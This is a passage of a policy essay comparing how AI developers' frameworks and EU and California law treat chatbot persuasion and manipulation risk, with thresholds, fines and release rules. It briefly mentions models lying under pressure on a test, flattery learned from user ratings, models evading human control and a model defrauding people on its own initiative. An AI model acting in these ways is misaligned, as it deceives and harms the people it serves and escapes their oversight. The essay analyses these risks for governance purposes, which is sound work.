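| Unless the whole interval is below 10 | 99% | 68% |

If a model is restricted only on proof of danger, the dangerous model will be released 93% of the time. Requiring proof of safety before release will almost always catch it, but will also restrict the safer model two times out of three. The two rules also give developers different incentives to fund research. A study with 16 times as many participants would reduce the standard error to 1 point, and a developer that required proof of safety could then clear the safer model almost every time. If the developer instead required proof of danger, it would catch the dangerous model about half the time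 rather than 7%, so the larger study could only prevent a release it would otherwise have made.

Google sets "alert thresholds" below its Critical Capability Levels, so that a model should trigger a closer look before it becomes dangerous. The framework gives no figure for the manipulation alert threshold, and Google can move an alert threshold if it judges that a model is still far from the Critical Capability Level. Version 3.1 also introduced a tier of lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. This tier so far covers weapons and models that might evade human control, but not manipulation.

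This is a practical worry for Gemini 3 Pro, because Kowal and colleagues doubt the precision of Google's study. For other risks, developers have sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when they couldn't rule it out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal compliance document from May 2026, mentions that the company has done this, and Anthropic did it for biological weapons with Mythos 5.1. Neither company can do the same for persuasion, because neither has a threshold for it.

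### Developers without a threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for models that could take over AI research, but none for persuasion. In a 2024 version, the company said that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but that it didn't yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. Anthropic does run election tests and simulated influence campaigns before it releases a model. A bad result would presumably lead to more safety training, but no published rule ties a particular score to a particular decision.

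Meta's framework of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI credits it as one source of its own five criteria. Meta also required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable, so OpenAI appears to have added "measurable".

xAI's framework of August 2025 has no persuasion threshold either, but it does put a number on a related tendency. To be fit for release, a model has to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test in which it comes under pressure to contradict what it believes. This is a measurable rule that anyone with access to the model can check. It is also a very loose one, and it would miss a model that persuades people by selecting true facts.

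### What European law forbids

In the European Union, some manipulation is illegal whatever a developer's framework contains. Article 5 of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems from the market and from use if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its objective *or its effect* is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
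- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

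The ban requires both process harm (a manipulative method) and outcome harm (significant damage). A chatbot that tricks pensioners out of their savings meets every condition. The companion apps that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye probably don't, if the only result is a few more messages. A chatbot that uses honest arguments to talk someone into a ruinous investment is outside the ban because its method is not manipulative. Covert political persuasion is the hardest case. If a model poses as a neutral guide and tilts someone's view of a congestion charge, its method may well be manipulative, but it is far from clear that influencing a vote on traffic policy significantly harms anybody.

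Prosecutors would face the same baseline problem as researchers, because they would have to show that people would otherwise have decided differently. For a single victim, this is often guesswork. But the law also covers harm to groups, and randomised experiments are good at measuring a system's effect on a group. A regulator that could order a company to run such an experiment, or to hand over the results of past ones, would have much better evidence than individual complaints.

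The word "effect" makes the ban broader than Google's threshold, because a company could break the law without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. It is less certain whether the ban could cover ordinary sycophancy, because the technique must be "purposefully" manipulative and a model that has learned flattery from user ratings has no obvious purpose. The philosophers' dispute about intention therefore matters here too, since it could affect whether a company is fined.

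### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

Article 5 applies to systems that people sell or use. The AI Act also requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this.

The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It describes the last as the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. For each of the four, a provider that signs the Code agrees to:

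1. Write a safety framework and share it with the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models.
2. Work out how the harm could come about, test the model with up-to-date methods, and estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be.
3. Define measurable risk tiers in advance and decide by them whether the risk is acceptable.
4. Add safeguards, and hold the model back if the risk is still too high.
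5. Send the AI Office a report on the model, with the reasons for releasing it.
6. Keep monitoring the model after release, and report serious incidents.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, must still show the AI Office by other means that it meets its duties under the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

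Because of the Code, OpenAI's official documents cover manipulation again, a year after the company removed persuasion from them. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and defines it mainly in terms of influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. OpenAI says that this document is a way to meet legal requirements and that the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation for managing the most serious risks.

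In the document, OpenAI sets three tiers for every risk except manipulation. It says its approach to manipulation is still exploratory and that it may be best to address these risks by monitoring models after release instead of testing them beforehand. OpenAI has a point about influence operations, because a request for a political post can look innocent until an investigator sees that the same person is running 50 accounts. But monitoring starts only once people are using the model, and it can't cover models they download and run themselves. OpenAI's approach also fits poorly with a Code that calls for tests and measurable tiers, and it is unclear whether the AI Office will accept it.

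The bar for harm is much lower in this document than in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. These thresholds are 40 times lower than 2,000 deaths and 200 times lower than $200 billion, and large-scale fraud could easily cause $1 billion of losses. But the losses must arise "from a single incident". A million thefts of $1,000 each add up to $1 billion, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether a million separate conversations would count as one incident. This matters because the damage from persuasion is usually spread across many small harms.

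California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, and it has no category for influence campaigns. It covers crimes such as theft and extortion when a model commits them without meaningful human oversight, so a model that defrauded people on its own initiative might fall under the law, while one that helped a human fraudster would not.

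### Should a framework track only what it can measure?

The best argument for OpenAI's measurability rule is that a threshold doesn't constrain a company unless there is a test for it. If a company promises to stop at "High" persuasion but decides only later what "High" means, it can always conclude that its newest model falls just short. Employees, journalists and regulators would have no test result to challenge that conclusion, whereas an agreed test would at least let them see the score and ask why the company went ahead.

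The rule also protects useful models. If suspecting that a model might be dangerously persuasive in some untested setting were enough to stop a release, developers could release nothing, or they would learn to ignore the category. In practice, one model after another received the same persuasion rating under the 2023 framework, which may have looked reassuring while providing little information.

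The lack of a test for persuasion may reflect how little money people have spent on building one more than how small the risk is. Biology has demanding tests because developers, governments and charities paid for them. A company that takes persuasion off its list of risks has less reason to pay for a persuasion test, so the risk stays unmeasured and the company can keep citing the lack of a test as a reason to leave it out.

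These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a company can decline to set a threshold for something it can't measure and still commit to finding a measure. OpenAI's Research Categories are a commitment of this kind, and neither argument is a reason to leave persuasion out of them. Researchers have published most of the large experiments on chatbot persuasion since April 2025, which strengthens the case for adding it.

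None of this gives developers a way to measure catastrophe, but they don't need one to set an early warning. A developer could commit to running a larger field trial whenever a model raises at least twice as much money as professional canvassers *and* people who talked to it still give more a month later. Both conditions are measurable, and a model could fail to meet either. Claude Opus 4.6 has already met the first. Nobody tested the second at one month, but the effect was no longer detectable at a follow-up after four and a half months.
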